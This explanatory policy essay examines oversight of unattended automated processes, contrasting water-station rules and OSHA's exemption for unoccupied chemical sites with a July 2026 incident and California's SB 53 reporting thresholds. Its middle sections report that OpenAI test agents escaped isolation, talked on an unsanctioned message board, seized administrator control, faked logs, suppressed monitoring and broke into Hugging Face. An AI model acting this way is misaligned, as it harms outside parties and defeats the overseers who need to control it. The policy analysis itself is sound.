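# Oversight of automated AI processes when no person is present to trigger it

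## How safety rules are switched on, and what a person on the scene contributes

Legislatures and agencies usually write safety rules to take effect only under certain conditions, such as when a company has workers on a site, someone gets hurt, a customer complains or a driver breaks the speed limit. Most of these conditions involve a person. As long as dangerous equipment needed people to run it, lawmakers could count on someone being there. Software, increasingly built on artificial intelligence, now runs pumps, trades shares and makes purchases with nobody present. A rule that depends on a person may then fail to apply even though the danger has not changed.

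Suppose a private company owns a pumping station that supplies a town with drinking water, and two workers staff it. One night a pipe joint fails, water floods the pump hall and pressure in the mains starts to fall. One worker hears the noise, switches off the pump and phones a supervisor. The other slips, breaks a hip and goes to hospital. Within a day the company has to report the injury, an inspector may be on the way, and everybody knows who was on shift. Now suppose software runs the station alone and the same joint fails. The control program treats the falling pressure as high demand and speeds up the pump. The town's water is at least as much at risk as before, but there is no injury to report because nobody was there to get hurt. Nobody hears the water either, so the company may learn of the failure only when customers ring about dry taps.

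The second station is an unattended process, in which no person approves, watches or receives the individual actions while it runs. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of automation. Engineers distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve each action, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human involvement in AI systems, compares the person on the loop to a switch rather than a gate, because the process runs to its result unless that person intervenes. A process with a person on the loop is still attended, and becomes unattended once people receive only a summary afterwards.

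Companies may drift to that point. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes, defends and tests software, describes people moving from approving actions to monitoring them to reading summaries. Part of the cause is complacency. When a system is usually right, the people overseeing it, even experts, stop really checking it, and training does little to help. The process is then effectively unattended, even if someone is still assigned to oversee it. Speed is the other part. When software repairs a flaw in seconds, waiting for human approval slows it down, so managers remove that step. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is today's default, but many expected to step back to supervising. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human" as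 confidence grew.

### Three kinds of trigger

A coverage trigger is the fact that brings an activity under a rule. One common trigger is having employees. OSHA, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, enforces a statute that defines an employer as a person in a business affecting commerce "who has employees", excluding federal and state government. Under federal regulations, in *Coverage of Employers Under the Williams-Steiger Occupational Safety and Health Act*, this is the controlling definition for coverage. A company that ran the invented station with software and employed nobody would fall outside the statute. If the company instead had office staff in another town, the statute would cover it, but there would be no worker to protect at the station itself.

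An event trigger is the occurrence that starts a duty or an investigation. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye* requires an employer to report a worker's death from a work-related incident within eight hours, and a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within twenty-four. At a station with no workers present, this duty never arises. Event triggers can also be based on damage. US pipeline regulators call an incident significant if it kills someone, puts someone in hospital or does more than $50,000 of damage in 1984 dollars, according to *Gas Pipeline Safety*, from the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The damage test can apply even where no one is present, provided somebody finds the damage.

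A system-state trigger is an event trigger tied to a measured condition of the system, such as price, pressure or the number of customers cut off, rather than to harm to a person. For example, *Boil Water Notices* (2017), from the TCEQ, Texas's environmental regulator, requires a water supplier to warn its customers within twenty-four hours if pressure in the pipes drops below 20 pounds per square inch. The rule applies even if nobody has fallen ill, because low pressure can let untreated water flow back into the system. The warning can end only after measurements show that the supplier has restored pressure and disinfectant levels, and a laboratory finds the water samples clean.

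A trigger of this kind, if sensitive enough to protect people, will sometimes disrupt a city when there is no danger. When a treatment plant in Houston lost power and pressure dipped, the city issued a boil water notice to 2.2 million people, and the school district closed its schools for a day. The mayor's office said that it believed the water was safe but had no choice under the rule, as WaterWorld reported in *Houston issues boil water notice for city's 2.2 million residents*. But the rule works as well in an empty station as in a staffed one, so long as the gauge is accurate and its reading reaches someone.

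### Four jobs for one person

The workers at the staffed station contributed to oversight in four ways, but their employer probably thought of only one or two of those contributions as work.

The rule protects people on site, and their presence gives the workplace regulator its reason to be interested in the building. An exemption for unstaffed chemical sites can therefore look sensible to those who write it.

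People on the scene were also witnesses, who noticed trouble and reported it. Neighbours and passers-by do this too, unpaid and often without knowing it. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies: "police patrols", in which Congress goes looking for misconduct, and "fire alarms", in which it relies on affected people to complain. Fire alarms take much less of Congress's time and effort, but they depend on someone being close enough to notice the problem.

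Each worker, and the company behind them, was an answerable party, meaning a person or organisation that an authority can cite, license, order or sue. Police who stop a driverless car may have nobody to ticket. But Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) show in *Humans in the Loop*, a legal study of people inside automated decisions, that having a person to blame has drawbacks as well as benefits. They borrow the terms "liability sponge", for someone who takes the blame without real power over the outcome, and "moral crumple zone", for someone whose blame shields the technology and its makers. In 2017 the US destroyer John McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died, after a confusing navigation system had let the crew transfer steering control without knowing it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known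 consequence.

Finally, the workers were operators who could stop the process. Crootof and colleagues call this a resilience role, one of nine reasons they find for putting a human in a loop. Their list covers people inside a decision process, so it leaves out bystanders, such as a neighbour who smells gas. Operators need good information to know when to step in. At Three Mile Island in 1979, staff let the cooling water fall below the top of the reactor core, partly because an instrument showed an open valve as closed.

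Automation can take away any one of these jobs and leave the other three. The invented station again serves as the example.

| Job | A change that removes this job alone | A remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Protected person | Staff run the pumps from a distant control room, with cameras and a stop button | Base coverage on the hazard, such as pressure or stored chemicals, and not on staffing |
| Witness | Staff stay on site, but software filters out the alarms and noises they used to notice | Send an independent signal to someone outside the station |
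| Answerable party | Staff stay, but a chain of software suppliers sets the pumps and no contract says who answers for the settings | Name a responsible owner or licence holder in advance |
| Operator | Staff watch, but the software acts too fast for them or locks the manual controls | Automatic shutdown, manual override and a person on call |

Water regulators have been supplying such remedies for years. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Automatic and Remote-Controlled Stations* requires an automatic pumping station to have equipment that reports when the station is out of service, unless the state agency approves otherwise. This equipment does one of the jobs a person on the scene would do. Wisconsin goes further for unattended plants that treat water for acute contaminants. Its Administrative Code lists alarms for pump failure, flooding, intrusion and loss of power, among others,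 and requires a manual that names who responds first and who responds second.

The fullest set of requirements is in *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012), from the Great Lakes – Upper Mississippi River Board, a body of state and provincial health officials. Its policy on unattended plants that treat river or lake water requires every major alarm to shut the plant down and forbids an automatic restart. A certified operator must be on standby within reasonable reach, and the plant must also be checked on site at least once a day. Before running the plant unattended, the owner must run it for at least six months with an operator on duty to prove that the system is reliable. These requirements don't have to replace the person being protected, because that person is the customer at the tap, who is still there when the staff have gone.

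### Which authority, who pays, who notices

Anyone who designs oversight for an unattended process has three questions to settle. The first is jurisdiction, or which authority may act. Workplace safety law often decides this by place. In the United States, for example, one way to report an injury is to contact the OSHA office nearest the site. But a pumping station's control software may run in another state under contract to a foreign supplier, and a deal between two software agents may have no site at all. The second question is liability, or who pays. A day without tap water costs shops and schools money even if everyone stays healthy, and the owner, the software supplier, an insurer or the customers will bear that cost. The third is monitoring, or who or what notices that something has gone wrong.

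The answers depend on whether a rule acts before or after harm. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for measures taken before or during operation to prevent failure. It uses "oversight" for policy and governance, or for measures taken after the event to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid the next one. The six-month trial and the automatic shutdown act before harm. Injury reports and lawsuits act after it, as does a reporting threshold like California's for AI incidents where that threshold depends on injury. A near miss is an event that broke a safeguard but did not cause the harm the safeguard was meant to prevent. Near-miss reports also come after the event, but they can arrive before anyone suffers.

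Rules that act after harm are more vulnerable when no people are present, because a lawsuit needs a claimant who knows of the loss and can trace it to someone. Rules that act before harm need no victim, but the designer must be able to say in advance what the system may and may not do. Manheim and Homewood add that oversight can prevent a failure only through some control. For example, an alarm at the hypothetical station achieves little if no person or device can stop the pump.

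### What a missing witness costs

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on bystanders. Suppose a station has 100 faults. Its instruments catch 60, and bystanders, working independently of the instruments, catch half of the remaining 40, so 20 go unnoticed. Without bystanders, 40 would go unnoticed. The share of faults missed would double, even though the share caught would fall only from 80% to 60%.

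In general, if instruments catch a share *d* of faults and bystanders catch a share *b* of the rest, the share missed is (1 − *d*)(1 − *b*). Removing the bystanders multiplies the missed share by 1/(1 − *b*), however good the instruments are. The instruments in the example would have to catch 80% of faults to bring the missed share back to 20% without bystanders, which means halving the number they miss.

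The word "independently" is important here. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) concludes that a person working with a highly capable system matters only when they contribute something the system lacks, such as a separate source of information. A guard who reads the same faulty gauge as the alarm system adds almost nothing, so *b* is close to zero, while a neighbour who sees water running down the road may add a great deal.

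Figures on pipeline leaks suggest that people inside and outside the operating companies both catch many of them. A US federal study found that pipeline control rooms identified only 17% of leaks in hazardous-liquid lines and 16% in gas transmission lines, and that members of the public were more likely to spot a spill than the companies' own detection systems. These figures come from SEJ's *Study Finds Flaws in Pipeline Leak Detection Systems*, a news summary that predates the study's final version, *Leak Detection Study* (Shaw, Phillips and colleagues, 2012). Instruments may have improved since then.

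Fraud offers a more recent comparison. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the ACFE, an association of fraud examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded their own employers. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, according to the press release in Folsom Local News, *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag*. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, according to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*, so employees' tips exposed nearly a quarter of the frauds. A purchasing department made up of software agents would have no employees to report fraud. Neither set of figures gives a value for *b*, because both count only the leaks and frauds that somebody found.

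People also catch false alarms. Crootof and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MIDAS accuse people of benefit fraud and start taking their wages with no human involved. An audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong. When a human reviewer took part, the figure was 44%, which is still very high, and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

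### When nobody is near the hazard

There is a reasonable case for doing less. Safety rules exist largely to protect people, they cost money, and an inspector who visits empty buildings has less time for occupied ones. Taking the workers out of the pump hall was itself a safety measure, since they can no longer be hurt there. Requiring handrails and fire drills in a building that no one enters would be silly. Keeping a person on site just for appearances doesn't help either. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* warns of systems that include humans merely to satisfy regulators, with no real effect on performance.

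This argument is right for some processes. An automated warehouse that can damage only its owner's stock probably needs little public oversight once the staff have left, because the owner bears any loss and so has a strong reason to watch for it.

Whether it holds elsewhere depends on the kind of harm. It fails if the harm can travel, because people may live downstream or drink the water even when the building is empty. It also fails if the harm to other people's property, or to services they rely on, would be serious. It also matters whether harm builds up unseen. A slow leak or a run of small wrong payments may expose nobody to danger on any given day, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence that all is well. Even in workplaces full of potential witnesses, the typical fraud in the ACFE's cases went on for twelve months before anyone detected it.

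## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion and California's injury threshold

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. No person directed the attack. A California law already required AI developers to report certain incidents to the state, but on 10 August a state official told legislators that this one fell short of the law's injury threshold. The law was written for advanced AI and was less than a year old, yet it left a gap similar to the one in the invented pumping station example, where a hall flooded but there was no injured worker to report.

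### Ten weeks of warnings

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its public products so that it could see the models' full ability, and it ran the tests on computers it had tried to isolate from the internet. The models worked as agents, programs that carry out a long series of actions towards a goal without waiting for instructions at each step. Over several weeks, they got past the isolation and searched other companies' systems for the test answers.

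Nobody was following the models' actions as they happened. OpenAI had software that reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works and flags misbehaviour, but it acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) that it did not run that software on these tests. The tests were therefore an unattended process, although ordinary security tools were running and staff sometimes checked on them.

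The first sign was a note that an agent in a training run left in a shared software store on 12 May, asking other agents for a file it needed but could not reach. Other agents found the note and left their own, and the store became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. In early July, the leaders responsible for the security response still did not know about the board or what the messages meant.

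On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The responders traced the activity to one of the hacking tests and to agents using the message board, which was largely correct. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A week later, late on 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the shared store out of service. The outage led to the first forceful response. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the store. They shut it down, cancelled the agents' credentials, and spent that day and the next closing the gaps they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet with a new message board.

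From 11 July, OpenAI's models were inside the production systems that serve Hugging Face's users. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and ended it two days later, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 16 July it disclosed the break-in and said it had gone to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

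OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July over activity on its own network, where agents had again been gaining control of machines. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, ten weeks after the first note.

*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which California's attorney general later filed against OpenAI, states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's technical report says its own alert came first. The two accounts are closer than they look, because OpenAI's tools did detect a problem in its own systems before the companies shared information, but that alert did not indicate a connection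 with Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's records were needed to confirm one. In both accounts, Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI, whose models were carrying it out, and law enforcement knew of it at least three days before OpenAI's alert.

Most of the earlier dates come from OpenAI alone, which has an interest in how they look, though they are hardly flattering. A team saw something in May, responders saw more in June, and in July everyone had to look because of an outage. People had therefore noticed some of what was happening during the tests, but nobody had both the authority to stop the process and a rule for when to use it. People acted after the outage because a service had stopped working, although those on call had accepted much the same activity while the service ran.

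This also bears on OpenAI's preferred remedy, more monitoring. OpenAI says its current software for reading models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI improved the software using what it had learned from the incident, so the comparison favours the software. People had also looked into an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue. Another alert would have helped only if the person answering it had made a different decision.

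Some of the agents might also have served as witnesses. OpenAI quotes the written reasoning of agents that called the activity on the board unethical and took no further part. But their refusal did not warn anyone, and the attack continued without them.

### Four kinds of reportable incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. This coverage trigger suits an unattended process well because it does not require anyone to be on site. The model does not have to be on sale either, which matters because the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Europe's reporting rules may not cover that model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier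 signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

The difficulty lies in which events trigger a report. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

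| Kind of incident | Harm the act requires | The July intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury | No, because nobody got hurt |
| A "catastrophic risk" comes true | In effect, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | The conduct fits but the scale does not |
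| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody got hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and must fall outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Arguable |

The second kind depends on the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a model that carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. Legislators had therefore anticipated almost exactly what happened in July, but they made it reportable only at the scale of a disaster. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the damage reached a billion dollars.

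Under the third kind, the duty to report depends on where a runaway model happens to end up. If the agents had searched for their answers on a hospital's computers and a patient had been harmed when the records froze, OpenAI would have had to report it. The failure at OpenAI, and what the state could learn from it, would have been the same as in the actual intrusion.

The fourth kind requires no victim, and summaries of the law tend to omit it. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, says the duty covers death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, gives a similar summary in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, and adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

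That reading of the exclusion is too broad. The act excuses deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the behaviour is deceiving the developer to defeat its controls. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking against targets that the test supplied. KQED draws this distinction elsewhere in the same article, writing that the models "were told to hack" but were not told to leave the building. Besides, the first notes and the first disallowed internet access came from training runs, not evaluations.

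Two other conditions, deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk, are harder to meet. Using a message board without permission breaks a rule, but it is not obviously a deceptive technique aimed at OpenAI. Falsifying records would be a much stronger case, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that an independent investigation found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. On catastrophic risk, OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that today's models could cause loss-of-control incidents. Its lawyers could answer that agents hunting for test answers are a long way from killing 50 people. Both positions are reasonable. That is a serious weakness in a reporting rule, because the company that would have to report is also the first to decide whether it must.

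A later episode might fit this clause better. The attorney general's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI reported in early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Agents doing everyday work inside a company are not in an evaluation, so OpenAI could not use that excuse, and the argument would be about deception and the size of the risk.

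### The state's view

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the committee on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Snow said the state knew of this incident, and of similar ones at Anthropic and Meta, through voluntary public disclosure. Snow added that the office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with legislators if the thresholds needed to change.

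Snow spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their technical reports. The evidence of faked logs became public only then. The office may have had private information from OpenAI, but the public record supports its answer much better for the three kinds of incident that require physical injury or catastrophic harm than for the fourth.

A spokesperson for the office later defended the law to Mission Local, saying SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company ...". That limit makes sense for ordinary thefts of passwords and customer records, since California already makes hacked companies disclose data breaches. But that duty falls on the victim, and in July the victim reported promptly but could not name its attacker. On the state's reading, the company that could have explained the attack had no duty to report anything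 to the state.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, offered another defence of the status quo at the hearing, perhaps unintentionally, by suggesting that the companies' voluntary accounts would probably be more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53. She was right about the level of detail, since OpenAI later published a long technical report, while the act requires little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. But OpenAI disclosed its role after Hugging Face had made the attack public and found traces of OpenAI in its own records. Disclosure has been patchier when no victim spoke up. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to an earlier, undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

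Even without an incident, SB 53 requires a large developer to send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Members of the public may also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed its own report, but the state has to review only developers' reports. The act also protects employees who raise concerns, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The team that noticed the agents in May would have had trouble showing either if it had merely seen them passing notes.

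Starting in 2027, the section reproduced by Counsel Stack also requires the office to publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The best-documented AI intrusion of 2026 would not qualify for that summary under the office's interpretation.

### A vetoed bill and two similar laws

California nearly adopted a different reporting trigger in SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report certain events that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage, even if no harm had occurred. These events included a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls.

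The July intrusion fits both descriptions. OpenAI could still have argued that the intrusion raised no risk of harm on that scale, but its own talk of a warning shot would have made that argument awkward. Wiener, who was running for Congress at the time, told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the incident. He had a political incentive to say so, but the bill's wording supports the claim.

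SB 1047's wording would arguably have mattered before July. In May, agents exploited OpenAI's systems to gain forbidden internet access, and in June they took administrator control. Both look like failures of technical controls, even though nobody outside the company had yet been harmed. Besides reporting, the bill would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Newsom objected on other grounds, arguing in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

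The legislature narrowed SB 53 before passing it. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030 and set the revenue threshold for large developers at $100 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Amendments removed the audits, raised the threshold to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to make adjustments by regulation, which leaves California with one less way to respond to a case like this without a new bill.

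New York has since passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois has passed SB 315. Snow told the committee that both are very similar to SB 53. If they use the same list of incidents, the July intrusion would count under either law only if a regulator accepted the argument about deception. A shared threshold is easier for companies to comply with than three different rules, but it also means that a developer whose model escapes and hurts nobody may not have to report it to any of the three states.

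Some of the pressure to change SB 53 now comes from the industry. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but since the attack they have publicly called for a stronger SB 53, Mission Local reports.

### The attorney general's route

The state acted despite the reporting threshold. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

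The caption of the complaint cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and endangered the public by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He is asking a judge to order changes and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue. In a statement that Boone quotes, OpenAI said the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court has yet tested the allegations.

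General laws like these are useful when no person is present, because the attorney general can argue about danger and deception without identifying an injured victim. The office argued in its announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". Who is liable to Hugging Face, and for how much, is a separate question.

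But a lawsuit is a slow way to find things out. This one came four months after the attack, and it could begin only because the attack was already public. The complaint draws on statements and findings that OpenAI published voluntarily, so it may also discourage other AI companies from the openness on which the state has been relying.

### What a near-miss rule would have caught

In May and June, agents broke a safeguard but nobody outside OpenAI appears to have been harmed, so those events were near misses. The July events went further, because harm had begun by the time agents reached Hugging Face.

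Before the break-in on 11 July, OpenAI staff made three discoveries that a duty to report near misses would clearly have covered. How useful those reports would have been depends heavily on the deadline. The table compares the 15 days in SB 53 with the 72 hours in SB 1047, counting from the day of each discovery.

| What staff had found | Report due after 15 days | Report due after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
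| Agents on the internet without permission, about 26 May | 10 June | 29 May |
| An alert traced to a hacking test, 27 June | 12 July | 30 June |
| Agents with administrator-level control, 5 July | 20 July | 8 July |

Under SB 53's 15-day deadline, only the May discovery would have led to a report before agents entered Hugging Face. The June report would have been due a day after they entered, and the July report on the day OpenAI made the connection itself. Software agents can do a lot in 15 days. The Assembly's background paper cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of two or three a minute.

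A report would not have stopped anything by itself, either. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports and allows it to pass them on, but the reporting section gives it no power to halt a test. The more likely benefit would have been inside OpenAI, where someone would have had to decide whether the events of late May were reportable, and the team that saw them would have had to raise that question with people who had the authority to answer it. In fact, the leaders running the July response did not know what that team had seen.

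Other companies would benefit too. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs, as Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing. It found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations after someone mistakenly connected a test to the internet. Anthropic had not known to look for such cases before the disclosure, and a warning in June might have prompted the search a month earlier.

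Companies routinely report software flaws to whoever can fix them. Following this practice, OpenAI told the maker of the shared store within a day or two, on 6 July, about the flaw its agents had exploited. No comparable practice required OpenAI to warn anyone that its agents had found and used the flaw on their own initiative.

### Too many reports

The usual objection to near-miss rules is that they produce more reports than a regulator can handle, and it has some merit here. Models under test routinely try forbidden actions. In a later review of training runs, covering millions of task attempts, OpenAI found that models probed the limits of their environment increasingly often as one run went on. If only one attempt in a thousand involved forbidden probing, a million attempts would yield a thousand reports. A regulator that received that many every week would soon stop reading them, and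 a company that had to write them would find reasons to look less closely.

The number falls sharply if the trigger is a successful breach rather than an attempt. Anthropic's three intrusions in 141,000 logs equal about 21 per million. That rate comes from one company's tests in one field, and other companies' rates could be much higher or lower. Still, it suggests that a rule limited to successful breaches would give a state office few enough reports to read.

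SB 53's drafters could have kept its structure and added a fifth kind of incident. It could cover a frontier model that, without its developer's permission, enters someone else's computer system or account, takes administrator control of a system meant to contain it, or disables or falsifies the records its developer uses to monitor it. The exception for evaluations would apply only to actions against targets the evaluation supplied. For lesser breaches, large developers could report just the number in the summaries they already send the state every few months.

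This wording would have covered the administrator-level control that responders discovered on 5 July. With a 72-hour deadline, the state would have known about it three days before the attack on Hugging Face. The wording would also have covered an episode in late May, when agents used other people's Hugging Face accounts in work that OpenAI considers unrelated to the July attack. It would probably not have covered the 27 June alert, because responders did not yet know how much control the agents had. A looser rule would have covered that alert too, but would have led to many more reports.

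A reporting duty that starts on discovery can also make a company that monitors its models closely seem more dangerous than one that does not, because it will discover and report more. Any near-miss rule therefore needs a minimum standard of monitoring. OpenAI now requires software to read its models' reasoning in all training and evaluation where models at or above a certain capability can use tools. No state told OpenAI to do this, and it is free to drop the requirement.

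OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alert. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This is close to a dead man's switch, which stops a system unless someone keeps confirming that it may continue, except that a person still has to do the stopping. On 27 June, the responders knew that the activity was real but let it run because nothing seemed to require a halt. Under the new rule, a real alert of the highest severity is enough reason to halt, though it is unclear whether the June alert would have ranked that high. At the average pace of the July attack, agents would have carried out 70 to 90 more hacking actions in those 30 minutes. OpenAI says that it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown with no person involved.

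### Investigators from outside

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to check its account independently. It announced their involvement on 29 July in an update to its first statement on the attack. The two groups published a report with their own figures on 26 August. According to the report, about 1,200 agents had found the message board, and 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

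According to Mission Local, OpenAI restricted the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the first notes, the team that saw agents on the internet in May, and the days in which OpenAI connected its own alert to Hugging Face. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and repaired the damage. Their report is good evidence of how the agents behaved, but because of these limits the public still depends mainly on OpenAI to learn what people there knew and when. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the investigators' work but told Mission Local that it hardly touched on the company's organisational failures.

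Anthropic went further in October 2026, as did OpenAI in November, by bringing in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company instead of arriving after an accident. Such an evaluator could see a warning when it appears, without waiting for the company to choose which 18 days outsiders may examine. One who had been working alongside the internal team in late May might have asked why the security leaders had not heard about the message board. To help in such a case, the evaluator would need permission to examine managers' decisions as well as models' behaviour, and freedom to publish findings the company dislikes. SB 53 guarantees neither, because it does not require developers to bring in outside auditors.

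## Unstaffed chemical sites and rural pipelines

California's law covered OpenAI even though nobody was watching its tests, and the gap appeared only when officials looked for an injury. The absence of people matters earlier under the main US workplace rule on chemical accidents, which does not apply to a remote site where nobody is stationed, however much chlorine or flammable gas it holds. Environmental and pipeline regulators deal with similar hazards but first consider what a release could reach, so their rules are a useful comparison.

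### An exemption for empty sites

OSHA issued its rule on process safety management in 1992, after disasters that included the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed more than 2,000 people, and a 1989 accident at a Phillips 66 plant in Texas, which killed 24. OSHA's earlier standards dealt mostly with workers' daily exposure to chemicals, not large accidental releases. The new rule applies to any process that holds a listed chemical at or above a set quantity or, with some exceptions, at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid. Coverage depends on the hazard itself, so this kind of trigger would suit an unattended process well.

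The regulation *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR online edition) does not apply to "normally unoccupied remote facilities", so its coverage depends partly on whether people are present. To qualify for the exemption, a facility must have no permanently stationed employees, and employees may visit only periodically to check its operation and do necessary operating or maintenance work. The facility must also be geographically remote from all other buildings, processes or persons.

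OSHA explained its reasoning in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the notice that introduced the rule. It wrote that isolating a process from employees makes an uncontrolled release less likely to injure or kill them. It thought its older standards on compressed gases, flammable liquids and toxic substances would deal with the remaining hazards.

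OSHA's legal powers explain much of this. A consulting group for industry had suggested defining a catastrophic release as one that seriously endangered people "both within and outside of the immediate workplace". OSHA adopted the definition but removed the reference to people outside the workplace, because it had jurisdiction only over workplace safety. An unstaffed site therefore presents little of the danger that OSHA can take into account.

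When several industries argued that the rule should not cover their processes, OSHA agreed with the Chemical Manufacturers Association that the key question was whether the chemical was present at or above the threshold. Yet a normally unoccupied site can hold many times the threshold and still be exempt.

The American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry association, wanted to exempt any facility where a major accident could affect ten people or fewer, so that companies and OSHA could spend their limited resources on larger risks. OSHA refused because it had based the exemption on employees not being regularly present. The institute's test would have exempted some staffed sites. If the ten people included neighbours, it would also have left an unstaffed site next to a village under the rule, although OSHA's reasoning gives no grounds for covering such a site.

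### The duties that disappear

An exempt company has none of the duties in the rule. A covered company must have a team analyse what could go wrong in the process, and update that analysis at least every five years. It must inspect and test its tanks, pipes, relief valves, alarms and emergency shutdown systems. It must review the effect on safety before it changes the technology or equipment, and audit its own compliance every three years. It must also write operating procedures, train operators, consult employees and plan for emergencies.

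Some of these duties, such as consulting employees and training operators, matter less where nobody works, although the people who visit still need to know what they are doing. Testing alarms and shutdown systems matters more at an empty site, because nobody is there to notice when they fail. Reviewing changes does too. If a company handed control of a chlorine store to new software, the rule would probably require it to examine the technical basis and the safety effects first. An exempt company could make the switch without that review.

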